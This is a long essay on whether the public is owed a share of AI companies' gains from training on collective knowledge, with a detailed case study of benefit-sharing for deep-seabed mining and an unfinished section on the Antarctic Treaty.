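# Sharing the gains from AI built on collective knowledge: data dividends, access conditions, common heritage and public wealth funds

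## Why the public might be owed a share of AI's gains

Benefit-sharing rules send part of the gains from using a resource to people other than the user. States have written such rules for deep-seabed minerals, crop seeds and oil. Philosophers, campaigners and AI researchers now want something similar for artificial intelligence, because AI systems learn from text, code, images and recordings made by many millions of people, while a small number of companies collect the income. One proposal is a data dividend, a regular payment to the public from the revenue of companies that profit from data the public produced. Another is a contribute-back condition, which requires users of a shared resource, as a condition of access, to return money, data, improvements or services to it. A third is a sovereign wealth fund, owned by a state or its people, which could hold shares in AI companies and spend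 the returns on public purposes. These proposals all assume that the public has some claim on the gains, but people who accept that claim often disagree about what justifies it.

### What a model learns from

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts out as a huge set of adjustable numbers that produce gibberish. In pre-training, the developer cuts an enormous body of text into tokens (short chunks, often only a few characters long) and has the model repeatedly predict the next one. After each round of predictions, a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Whatever the model gets right about grammar or the boiling point of water comes from regularities in the text, since nobody programs these in. In post-training, the developer turns this predictor into an assistant by adjusting it towards sample answers that people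 wrote or rated highly.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes both stages in a public notice. It lists its sources as web pages its crawler collects, datasets it buys or finds openly available, some of its users' conversations, and material it generates itself. The notice also points out that a finished model does not store text as a database does. The company is therefore selling the model's abilities, and only rarely copies of the material it was trained on.

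Most companies keep secret the mix of data they train their models on, but the Allen Institute for AI released a model together with all of its training data in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses the pre-training corpus, lists the corpus's contents by weight: 76.07 percent web pages, 13.57 percent scientific PDFs, 6.89 percent computer code, 2.56 percent mathematical web pages and 0.86 percent research preprints. Wikipedia, which people tend to mention first as a source of training data, makes up 0.04 percent.

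The public has only outlines of what the big commercial models were trained on. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the AI Accountability Lab, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), reported that no developer had named the websites it crawls. The summaries do indicate size, and Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were each trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, along with images, audio and video. Ten trillion tokens is about as much text as a hundred million novels.

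"Collective knowledge" is a loose term. It includes Newton's mechanics, which nobody alive produced, as well as last year's forum answers and hotel reviews, whose authors are mostly alive and could in principle be paid. Much of the argument depends on which kind of knowledge one has in mind.

### From ground-rent to inherited knowledge

An early version of the claim is about land. In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. Cultivation made land far more productive, and he thought cultivators rightly owned that improvement. But the improvement can't be separated from the land, so those who owned the improvement came to own the land too, and everyone else lost their inheritance. Paine concluded that every landowner owes the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself, which nobody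 made.

Paine took the British government's estimate of the national capital, £1.3 billion, and assumed that a thirtieth of it passed to heirs each year. Taking a tenth of these inheritances, and about a fifth where there were no direct heirs, would raise some £5.7 million a year. This fund would pay every person, "rich or poor", £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50, as a right and not as charity.

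Paine's argument about land does not apply directly to data. He separates natural property (earth, air, water) from artificial property, "the invention of men", and holds that equal shares in artificial property are impossible because people contribute to it unequally. Text and code are artificial property. Paine's argument that does carry over is that whatever a person accumulates beyond the work of their own hands comes from living in society, and that they owe part of it back.

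Economists made this idea more precise with the concept of economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep labour and capital in their present use. When grain ran short in early nineteenth-century England, landlords' incomes rose sharply though they had done nothing new. David Ricardo traced the surplus to differences in the fertility and location of plots. John Stuart Mill extended the point to other wealth "created by circumstances", which he thought society might reclaim.

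Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued that most income in rich countries comes from social capital, by which he meant mainly stored knowledge: technology, and skill in organising and governing. He did not believe that laziness explained why people in poor countries earn far less. Comparing the richest countries with the poorest, he judged that social capital produces about 90 percent of income in a rich society. One could then defend a 90 percent income tax that returns the wealth "to its real owners", but he settled for a flat 70 percent. Half of the revenue would pay for all government programmes in the United States, and the rest would give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. Earners would keep 30 percent of their income, three times the 10 percent he attributed to their own efforts.

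Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly make this argument in their book *Unjust Deserts* and summarise it in *The Undeserving Rich*, published in Dollars & Sense. An American today who works no harder than one in 1870 produces perhaps fifteen times as much per hour. They attribute most of the difference to knowledge that came "through no effort of our own", so they call it a common inheritance. They cite Robert Solow, who attributed nearly 90 percent of American productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 to technical change, and William Baumol, who credited innovations since 1870 with nearly 90 percent of current output.

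The three 90 percent figures measure different things. Solow's is the share of growth over forty years that was left after he had accounted for labour and capital. Baumol's describes the level of output, and Simon's rests partly on what he called a "rough guess". All three indicate that inherited knowledge matters enormously, but they do not establish who should receive the income.

### The claim as it applies to AI

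Put as plainly as possible, the current argument has five steps.

1. A model's abilities come largely from material that people outside the company made.
2. The company paid almost none of them.
3. So part of the model's income comes from work that the company neither did nor bought.
4. Whoever deliberately draws a large gain from a joint effort should return a fair part of it to the people who keep that effort going.
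5. Nobody can trace who contributed what in so large a body of work, so the return should go to the public at large.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) puts a price on the unpaid work behind 64 language models by estimating what it would cost to pay people to write their training text from scratch. The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that people write 30 words a minute, with no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. At that rate, a novel would cost $150. Even so, the text would usually cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training run, and about 6,000 times as much for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

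The same calculation works for the open model above. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing for their larger model at $2.75 million, and its main training phase used 5.5 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, typing that out would cost roughly $9 billion. The comparison shows how much the company depends on other people's writing, but the $9 billion is not a debt. Nobody would commission the world's hotel reviews again at any price, and the people who wrote them had their own reasons, and many got what they wanted.

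The argument depends most on its fourth step, the moral one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) give the fullest defence of it so far in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They describe science and technology as a "global tree of knowledge", made up of a stock of knowledge inherited from the past and the schools, laboratories, infrastructure and public funding that keep adding to it. They argue that people who draw on this stock join a practice whose members are supposed to put something back, and that people who contribute to a success should get something in return.

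The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that benefits of this sort create enforceable debts. In his view, you do not owe your neighbour for music that drifts through your window. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers are not passive recipients, since they run an industrial effort to gather public knowledge and make money from it. That seems right, but it does not fully answer Nozick, whose objection was to coercion. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that philosophers agree much more about what fairness requires than about what a state may enforce. Their argument supports a moral duty for companies to share their gains. Justifying a compulsory levy also requires the premise that states may tax people who never consented, which nearly everyone outside Nozick's school accepts.

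One objection to paying everyone is that some people, such as subsistence farmers and small children, may not have contributed to a language model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that contributions are so entangled that paying everybody is the best practical way to avoid leaving out people with a real claim. For children, they rely on the historical stock of knowledge, to which no living person has a better title than any other. This argument also helps answer a complaint against *Unjust Deserts*, that a debt to the dead is not a debt to us. That is true, but if the dead left the knowledge to nobody in particular, the company that got to it first has no special title to it either.

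### What the objections leave standing

Knowledge is non-rival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others. Unlike a field that a landowner has fenced off, a web page remains available to everyone after a company trains on it, so it is not obvious what the public loses. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares AI to the enclosure movement, in which English landowners turned common fields into private property between about 1600 and 1800, but grants that on a narrow view AI leaves the existing commons untouched.

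Williams answers that a knowledge commons includes the people who produce and use the knowledge and the rules by which they maintain it, and that those people can run out of patience. Volunteers who maintain open-source software and edit Wikipedia now have to sort through large numbers of poor machine-written submissions, and AI companies' crawlers strain the sites. This harm is real, but it varies from one commons to the next and does not obviously grow with a company's profits. The better reply is that the five steps rest on the gain and do not require a loss. Non-rivalry therefore answers the charge of theft but does not remove the duty of reciprocity. And because one more reader costs almost nothing, charging people to read shuts out harmless uses, so it is usually wiser to let everyone learn and collect from those who end up making a lot of money.

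A related objection is that AI companies should be as free as anyone else to use facts and ideas, because nobody owns them. Kandpal and Raffel favour payment, but they give the best example in support of this objection. A software engineer reads a blog post about a programming language, uses it to speed up their employer's product and gets a raise. Few people would think the engineer owes the blogger a share. By the same reasoning, a company that reads a billion posts would owe the bloggers nothing either.

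A stronger argument than scale alone is that a right to use something does not include a right to keep all the income from it. Scale is a weak argument because if one use creates no obligation to pay, a billion uses create none either. Everyone may drive on a public road, for example, but haulage firms still pay road taxes. Creative Commons, which writes the licences used by much of the free web, takes this position in *Sharing in the Age of AI*. It holds that "ideas and facts belong to everyone" and also that those who benefit most from the commons must contribute back. But anyone who makes this argument concedes that the claim no longer looks like a copyright fee for particular works (the courts are dealing with those separately) and looks much more like a tax or a condition of access.

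AI's gains also depend on chips, electricity and engineers. The web existed for years before anyone made a chatbot out of it. Advocates of inherited knowledge overstate their case when they credit it with all the income that would be lost without it. Suppose a model earns 300 with text, chips and engineers, and nothing if any of them is missing. By this measure, each of the three is responsible for all 300, which adds up to 900. Simon's comparison of rich and poor countries has the same flaw. It shows how much income would disappear without social capital, but the same would be true of several other things.

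One remedy from game theory, the Shapley value, averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. In the example it gives each of them 100, but it treats all writers as one party. Removing a single author's pages leaves the model just as good, so a test that credits the writers together with everything credits each of them with almost nothing. This is a constant problem in data valuation, the attempt to estimate how much a given body of data adds to a model's performance or profit. Kandpal and Raffel note that an exact answer would require training a new model for every piece of text left out. The objection succeeds against any precise percentage, but it weakens the claim itself less, because the chipmakers and engineers have already been paid and most of the writers have not.

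Investors also need a return, or they will stop investing. That suggests taking the public's share from economic rent, the profit beyond what is needed to keep them investing. A sympathetic reviewer of *Unjust Deserts* at the School of Cooperative Individualism remarked that nobody had yet shown how much rent knowledge yields. This is a greater concern for AI because rival companies train on much the same public text. An input that is free to every competitor gives none of them an edge, so competition passes its value on to customers in lower prices. Lasting rents are more likely to come from scarce advantages such as advanced chips, exclusive data and customers who cannot easily switch. A levy on rent might therefore raise a large sum from one company and nothing from a competitor that trained its models on the same text.

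One objection is that the public already gets its share through lower prices. People get tutoring, translation and programming help for little or nothing, and these gains may well exceed any cheque a government could send. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) accepts that machine translation has served hospitals and refugees, but argues that this public benefit does not justify leaving the work behind it unpaid. It also distinguishes open models, which anyone can download, from proprietary ones, and this distinction seems to matter more than the general reply. A company that gives its model away has returned a good deal, while one that offers a cheap subscription can withdraw it next year and reaches only people who can get online, which by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's count leaves out two billion.

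Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that if access to AI is what the public gets in return for its knowledge, then access should be a right. Patents and copyrights expire, and libraries lend to rich and poor alike. On this view, the public's share could be guaranteed use of AI rather than money.

### Four standards of fairness

If the public is owed a share of AI's gains, how should a fund divide the money among a programmer who has answered thousands of questions on a public forum, an illustrator whose clients now use an image generator, a fisher who has never been online, and a wealthy executive who has published nothing?

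If the standard is reward for contribution, the programmer does well, the illustrator gets something if the generator learned from their pictures, and the other two get almost nothing. This standard best fits the complaint about unpaid work, but it is the hardest to carry out because data is hard to value. It could also entrench the richest AI developers, since only they could pay. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of writing the training text with the revenue of ten developers, and for eight of them the cost exceeded a tenth of a year's revenue.

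Equal shares would give all four people the same amount. Paine defended paying the rich too, partly to avoid "invidious distinctions" and partly because an inheritance belongs to its heirs whether or not they need it. Equal sharing suits the historical stock of knowledge and costs little to administer. It doesn't settle whether the shares should go to the residents of a city, the citizens of a country, or everyone on earth.

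If need determines who has a claim to the gains, the fisher comes first. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base this claim on human rights, and note that one person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day. The claim holds whether or not the fisher ever contributed any writing, but they admit that it weakens as people's basic needs are met and ends once they are. A fund that distributed money by need would send most of it abroad, which few national legislatures would vote for.

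Compensation for harm would go to people such as illustrators who have lost work to AI. Bot Populi reports that concept artists in games and entertainment have lost commissions as clients try out image generators. But the people AI harms are not always the people whose work trained it. A call-centre worker who loses their job to AI may have a strong claim despite contributing nothing to the model, while an author whose books were used to train it may have lost no sales. Compensation also requires showing that AI caused the loss, and payments should stop once they have covered it.

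Real schemes mix these standards. Paine called his £15 payment compensation for a lost inheritance, but he proposed paying it equally to everybody, including people whose families had lost nothing. Mixing the standards is harmless until the money runs short and someone has to choose which one to follow.

### Five questions for any arrangement

A principle for sharing gains needs specific terms before anyone can be paid. Five questions cover most of what matters in those terms: who pays, on what payment base (the quantity used to calculate the payment, such as sales, profit, output or shares), who receives, who decides, and what stops a payer from leaving. The answers can differ widely even when the underlying idea is similar, as they do in the plans of Paine and Simon.

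| | Paine | Simon |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Heirs | Everyone with an income |
| Payment base | Property passing at death, at a tenth or more | All income, at a flat 70 percent |
| Who receives | Everyone at 21, and yearly from 50 | Every inhabitant, every year |
| Who decides | The national legislature | The national legislature |
| What stops a payer from leaving | Land cannot move, though other property can | Little; Simon notes that multinational companies move capital around the globe |

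Both plans raise money from sources other than the resource that justifies them. Paine argues from land but takes a share of all inherited property, and Simon argues from knowledge but taxes wages. Philippe Van Parijs, whose case for a universal basic income Simon was supporting, saw nothing wrong with this, because shared ownership of society's resources doesn't require the money to come as dividends on public property. This freedom is useful for AI, because nobody can measure how much knowledge a company uses, and the available substitutes have very different effects. A charge on profit can raise nothing for years from a company with enormous sales, and the company can book its profit in another country. Output is harder to hide, but a charge on it falls as heavily on a struggling newcomer as on a rich incumbent. Shares pay nothing until the company distributes money or someone sells.

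Paine could mostly ignore holdouts, the states or companies that can exploit a resource while staying outside the sharing rules. Public text makes holding out easy because it exists in countless copies and one developer's use leaves no less for others. A developer in a country without a levy can train on the same pages as everyone else. Governments that want a share will usually have to withhold something other than the knowledge, such as access to their customers or to the chips and data centres on their territory.

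## The deep seabed: a common heritage that has yet to pay anyone

Polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps of ore containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie across much of the deep Pacific floor. The best-known field, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, lies between Hawaii and Mexico, beyond any country's waters. Under international law its minerals are the common heritage of humankind, which means that no state may own them and everyone must share in the benefits. No company has yet mined the nodules commercially, so there has been no mining revenue to share.

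In principle, sharing the gains from the seabed is much easier than sharing those from AI. When one company takes a nodule, nobody else can have it, so a charge is easy to justify, and an international body already exists to collect it. Yet nobody has received a payment in the nearly sixty years since a diplomat first proposed the arrangement.

### From Pardo's speech to the 1994 Agreement

The diplomat was Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, who addressed a committee of the General Assembly on 1 November 1967. He warned that the few states able to reach the ocean floor would divide it among themselves and place weapons on it. He asked the Assembly to treat the seabed beyond national waters as the "common heritage of mankind", under an international agency that would license mining and spend the income mainly on poor countries. The Assembly adopted the principle in 1970.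 Negotiators needed until 1982 to turn it into a treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. (The 1979 Moon Agreement borrowed the phrase, but few states joined it.)

Part XI of the Convention applies the principle to "the Area", its name for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), from IISD, a research institute that follows UN environmental talks, sets out the main rules. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area. Activities there must benefit humankind as a whole, with particular regard for developing states, and states must share the financial and other economic benefits equitably. The Convention created the International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, to administer these rules. Every party to the Convention is automatically a member.

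Poorer countries wanted to do some of the mining themselves as well as receive money from it. The 1982 text therefore created the Enterprise, an international mining company that would be part of the Authority. A private company applying for a site had to propose enough seabed for two mines, and the Authority would keep half as a "reserved area" for the Enterprise or a developing state.

The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the Convention. By 1994 it was about to enter into force, but hardly any rich industrial countries had joined. Governments therefore negotiated a second treaty, the 1994 Agreement, which overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict.

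| | 1982 text | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A mining company had to supply its technology to the Enterprise, on fair commercial terms, if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market | No such duty. The Enterprise and developing states must buy on the open market or form joint ventures, and the Authority may only ask companies and their governments to cooperate |
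| Production | A ceiling on seabed output, tied to growth in world nickel consumption, protected mines on land | No ceiling. Ordinary trade rules apply, including limits on subsidies |
| The Enterprise | Member states had to finance its first mine with interest-free loans and loan guarantees | Member states need not finance any of its mines. The Authority's secretariat does its work for now, and it must begin mining through joint ventures |
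| Payments by mining companies | $1 million a year before mining began, then 5 percent of the metal's value, rising to 12 percent (or a lower charge plus a share of profits) | No fixed rates, but they must be similar to those for mining on land |

The common heritage principle survived, along with the reserved areas and the duty to share money, but most of the measures that would have helped poor countries become miners were lost. The Enterprise still has only an interim director-general and does not operate a mine.

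These concessions persuaded Germany, Britain, Japan and most other rich states to join, but not the United States, whose objections had shaped many of the concessions. The American government signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention. In July 2026 the Authority's members elected Italy to its 36-seat Council on the understanding, IISD reports, that Italy would give up the seat if the United States joined.

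### From the mine to the treasury

Governments have not yet agreed how much a mining company should pay or who should get the money. *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a 2026 study by a lawyer and an economist (Bombaka and Tippet), traces how the money would flow under the current proposals. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, commissioned the study, and the study recommends a moratorium. But most of its calculations rest on material prepared for the International Seabed Authority, including a financial model by researchers at MIT and a sharing formula that the economist Dale Squires wrote for the Authority's Finance Committee in 2025.

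In the MIT model, a contractor (a company with a contract from the Authority) pays a royalty of 2 percent of the value of the metals it recovers in its first five years of production, and 6 percent after that. A royalty on value is hard to avoid because the price of nickel is public. Delegates are also negotiating an "equalisation measure", a further charge meant to stop seabed miners from paying less tax than their competitors on land. Bombaka and Tippet leave it out because the available documents do not make clear how it would work, and they do not expect it to change the order of magnitude.

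The Authority would pay its own administrative costs first. It would then fund the Enterprise and compensate developing countries that depend on exporting the same metals from mines on land, since seabed supply could push prices down. Everyone else would share what remained, with no guaranteed minimum.

The Authority has studied formulas that would divide that remainder according to each state's population and national income. Squires adds "distribution weights", which move some money from high-income states to poorer and more vulnerable ones. The effect seems mild. In the study's tables, Libya would at first receive $273,000 a year and Sierra Leone $159,000, although Sierra Leone is much poorer and has more people.

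### What six mines would pay

Bombaka and Tippet imagine six nodule mines in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, three opening in 2028 and three in 2031. Companies and governments hold 31 exploration contracts, so six mines is a reasonable guess, though nobody has shown that even one would make money. The amounts below are in millions of 2018 dollars a year (a 2018 dollar was worth $1.28 in 2025).

| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
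|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of metal | 5,550 | 12,600 | 16,050 |
| Contractors' revenue after royalty, before costs | 5,439 (98%) | 12,096 (96%) | 15,087 (94%) |
| Royalty to the Authority | 111 | 504 | 963 |
| Less administrative costs | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Less compensation to land-mining countries | 28 | 126 | 241 |
| Left to share | 70 | 365 | 709 |
| Average African state | 0.344 | 1.775 | 3.448 |
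| Average Pacific island state | 0.046 | 0.241 | 0.468 |

The average African state's share is 0.49 percent, or about $344,000 a year in the first period. Zambia would get slightly less, about 0.001 percent of its GDP, and even after 2035 its payment would reach only 0.014 percent of GDP. Nigeria's $1.9 million would be less than one cent per Nigerian. The Marshall Islands could expect $11,000 a year at first, while its government earns about $31 million a year selling access to its tuna. In the best years, the whole $709 million would come to about nine cents for each person on earth.

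The contractors' 98 percent is the gross revenue left after a 2 percent royalty, not profit. The companies must pay for ships, collecting machines, processing plants and crews out of it, and Bombaka and Tippet say that nobody can reliably estimate the profit from public information. It is therefore unclear whether the royalty is low. A 6 percent royalty would take more than half of the profit if costs were 90 percent of sales, but only about an eighth if costs were 50 percent.

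Some of the table's assumptions probably make the shared pool look too big. For instance, the table deducts nothing for the Enterprise and sets compensation at a quarter of the royalty. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Council in July 2026 about an economic model in which mines on land lose $1.9 billion in one peak year of seabed mining, about twice the largest royalty in the table. The Pew Charitable Trusts added that, according to the same research, developing countries' losses alone would exceed the Authority's income. The loss and royalty figures come from different models, so subtracting one from the other would not be reliable. But if the losses are anywhere near that large, compensating developing countries in full could leave nothing to share.

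Because so little money is expected, the Finance Committee has turned to an alternative, the Common Heritage Fund, which would pay for research, training and similar projects instead of sending money to governments. A management board would oversee the spending, with a scientific committee and an audit body. In 2025 the Committee recommended making the Fund a principal means of sharing benefits.

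Bombaka and Tippet object that the Fund would turn states from owners into applicants, and would favour countries that already have laboratories and people who know how to write proposals. They also worry that it would be a hidden subsidy to the mining industry, which would need some of the same research and monitoring anyway. Both are good reasons to be careful about who runs the Fund and what it pays for, but weaker reasons to prefer direct payments to states, because $70 million a year could train a lot of marine scientists, while the formula would send Tuvalu $5,000.

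Several governments are not yet willing to settle for the Fund. At the July 2026 meetings, Costa Rica complained that the Authority had cut off discussion of the alternatives. Together with Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, Switzerland and others, it asked for a study of all the options and for agreed sharing rules before mining begins.

### The unfinished mining code

The Authority has rules for exploration but none for commercial mining. The missing rules, called exploitation regulations, would complete its mining code. Mongabay, an environmental news site, reports that the Authority has worked on them since 2014 and had promised to finish by the end of 2026. The Council spent two weeks on the text in July 2026 without finishing it, and members decided against an extra meeting in October. Negotiations will resume in March 2027.

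Delegates still have not agreed how to share the benefits, or whether companies should pay for environmental damage that scientists cannot yet measure. Most countries think the regulations cover only nodules, but some think they also cover mining on underwater mountains and around hydrothermal vents. Delegates also have not settled whether the detailed technical standards must be ready at the same time as the regulations.

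In June 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state that had already lost its phosphate fortune, tried to speed up the rulemaking by invoking a clause of the 1994 Agreement. The clause gives the Council two years to finish the rules and requires it to consider applications to mine even if it misses that deadline. The deadline passed in 2023. States disagree about what the clause now obliges the Council to do, and the Council has not approved any mining contract under it.

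Meanwhile, opposition to mining has grown. By the end of July 2026, according to IISD, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause until scientists know more about deep-sea ecosystems and the effects of mining. But China argued that agreeing on the regulations would be the best response to anyone planning to mine without the Authority's permission, which others at the meeting took as a reference to a particular company.

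### The Metals Company and the American route

A private company needs a member state to sponsor its contract with the Authority. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds exploration contracts through two subsidiaries. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML). In March 2025 the firm announced that a third subsidiary, TMC USA, would ask the United States, rather than the Authority, for permission to mine. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that any unilateral action would violate international law. A month later President Trump signed an executive order to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters.

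An American statute from 1980, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issue exploration licences and commercial recovery permits beyond national waters. A company that mines under one of these permits pays nothing to the International Seabed Authority.

In March 2026 NOAA received TMC USA's amended application for both a licence and a recovery permit in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The company has also applied to explore a separate block of about 122,000 square kilometres. The company estimates that this block holds 1.02 billion tonnes of nodules, according to *The Metals Company’s seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone*. NOAA certified this second application in May, which moved it forward but did not grant a licence.

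On 30 September, the Center for Biological Diversity announced that it and the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi were suing NOAA over its certification of an exploration application from The Metals Company (*Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). They say the agency withheld material that the public had a right to see, including studies of the likely effects. On 9 November, Marine Technology News reported that the company expected a decision on its application for a licence and recovery permit by mid-December (*The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

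Applications under the American law also overlap with the Authority's reserved areas by about 80,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Austria. The 1994 Agreement left these reserved areas for the Enterprise and developing states but removed most of their other advantages.

The Authority responded with an inquiry. In July 2025 its Council asked for information on contractors who might be breaking their contracts. The secretary-general later wrote to 21 contractors, all of whom reported no problems. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission nevertheless sent questions to two of them. NORI asked the Commission to explain the questions and their legal basis, and the Commission's chair replied that it was not in session.

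NORI and TOML then sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes these as the first contentious proceedings brought before the Chamber. NORI asked the judges to suspend the inquiry until they had decided the case.

The judges did not do so, as Hong (2026) points out in *Before Exploitation Begins*. In NORI's case, they unanimously ordered the Authority on 18 July to follow due process and to give NORI enough information to answer the questions properly (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). They also told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. The Metals Company (2026) welcomed the orders as protection for its subsidiaries' rights, while the Authority stressed in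 its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* that the orders left the merits open. Both descriptions are accurate. The judges have not ruled on whether a contractor may keep its rights under the Authority while a sister company seeks to mine outside it.

For now The Metals Company can work through both the Authority and the United States. The same month, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, although TMC USA wants to mine many of the same areas under American law. France, Germany and several other members insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace complained that NORI had used its contract with the Authority to gather data for the American application. The Authority's Assembly, in which every member has a seat, discussed asking the Chamber for an opinion on mining outside the Convention but could not agree to do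 so.

The United States has also begun to lease seabed in its own waters, where the common heritage principle does not apply. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that one company offered $6 million in November for rights to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026) reported on 30 November that a federal court had halted the administration's Pacific seabed-mining plans, finding that regulators had failed to assess the risks to endangered marine life.

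### Why the money has not come

Poor economics probably explains most of the delay. Since 1980, the American statute has offered companies a way to mine without paying the Authority or waiting for its rules, yet IISD describes it as largely dormant until recently. If the sharing rules had been the main obstacle, some company would probably have used the statute decades ago. This is only rough evidence, because investors may also have avoided a mine whose legal title most of the world would dispute.

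Whether mining would pay today is less clear. Bombaka and Tippet cite recent assessments that found nodules hard to mine profitably at current prices because they are expensive to process. Many contractors have spent much less on exploration than planned. They blame the lack of regulations, though a company that had lost interest might well give the same reason. But The Metals Company's shares rose 13 percent on the morning it announced when it expected a permit decision, so some investors evidently expect mining to be profitable.

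Seabed mining revenue is also too small for better sharing rules to make it an important source of income for most people. Even if the Authority took all the revenue from the six mines, leaving the companies nothing to cover their costs, it would collect about $2 for each person on earth in the best years. A higher royalty could still make the arrangement fairer.

Doubts about environmental harm explain more of the recent deadlock than of the early delay. They are also the obstacle that higher payments are least likely to remove, since a country that fears permanent damage to an ecosystem will not change its mind because the royalty rises from 6 to 8 percent. Low revenue also strengthens the case against mining. Some delegates in Kingston were asking privately why they should risk both the seabed and the incomes of land-mining countries for such an uncertain return.

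The voting rules are a major reason for that doubt. The Convention requires the Council to adopt both the mining regulations and the sharing rules by consensus, which it defines as the absence of any formal objection, so any one of the Council's 36 members can block either. The 1994 Agreement changed how the Council votes on many other questions but kept this requirement. The search for consensus has also stalled lesser matters. In July, members again failed to agree on how to elect the Economic Planning Commission, which would help work out compensation for countries that mine on land.

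Majority voting would not necessarily have produced payments. A majority could have adopted regulations years ago, but it could not have made nodules profitable. It might also have locked in a low royalty over the objections of the countries the money was supposed to help, and outvoted governments might have left or never joined.

The United States has not yet cost the Authority any royalties, because nobody has mined commercially under US law. So far it has influenced the terms of the treaty regime, as other states gave up much of the 1982 bargain to persuade it to join, which it has not done. If it issues a recovery permit, the first commercial nodule mine in history might owe the Authority nothing.

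International law offers only partial help. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that duties to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage bind the United States as customary law, whether or not it joins the Convention. But the argument depends on separating those duties from Part XI's rules on who gets what, so it might make an American-licensed mine cleaner without making it share the proceeds.

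*Combating unregulated mining* (Wang, 2026) looks instead to how governments deal with illegal fishing. They cannot force every state to join a fisheries treaty, but they can close their ports to the boats and their markets to the catch. Nodules ought to be easier to intercept than fish because they are heavier and need specialised smelting. Such closures would do little, though, against a company that landed, processed and sold everything in the United States. The Authority's member states could also act against companies based in their territory, as Canada could against The Metals Company, because the Convention makes them responsible for ensuring that their nationals follow its rules in the Area.

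## Antarctica and the Moon: one treaty that held and one that few states joined

Every country that runs a research station in Antarctica belongs to the Antarctic Treaty, including the United States, which has never joined the seabed regime. The treaty was easier to negotiate than the seabed regime because its drafters left minerals and money out of the text.

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. All twelve had scientists working in and around Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but kept the option of doing so later. The disputes had already led to gunfire in 1952, when Argentine troops fired over the heads of a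 British party landing at Hope Bay.

### How the treaty works

Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) freezes territorial claims in Antarctica. A state can join without giving up its own claim or recognizing any other state's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one. Building a base therefore gives a country no legal title, which removes much of the reason to race for territory.

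The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions south of latitude 60°S, though soldiers may support research. States with a vote may send inspectors to any station at any time. The parties also promise to exchange scientists and research plans, and to make their results freely available as far as practicable.

Any member of the United Nations may join the Antarctic Treaty, but only "consultative parties" can vote. A country that joins after the original signatories gains a vote by doing "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition, and keeps it only while it continues the research. Measures take effect once every consultative party at the meeting has approved them. In 2023, 29 of the treaty's 56 parties could vote.

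This voting rule resembles a contribute-back condition, because a country earns a say in decisions by adding to results that everyone may use. But polar research is expensive, so the rule also keeps most poor countries out of those decisions.

It is hard to prove that the Antarctic Treaty prevented a war, because the continent has no permanent inhabitants and little military value. The best evidence comes from 1982, when Argentina and Britain, whose Antarctic claims overlap, fought over the Falkland Islands. Neither carried the fighting into the treaty area, and both stayed in the treaty.

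### Malaysia's campaign at the United Nations

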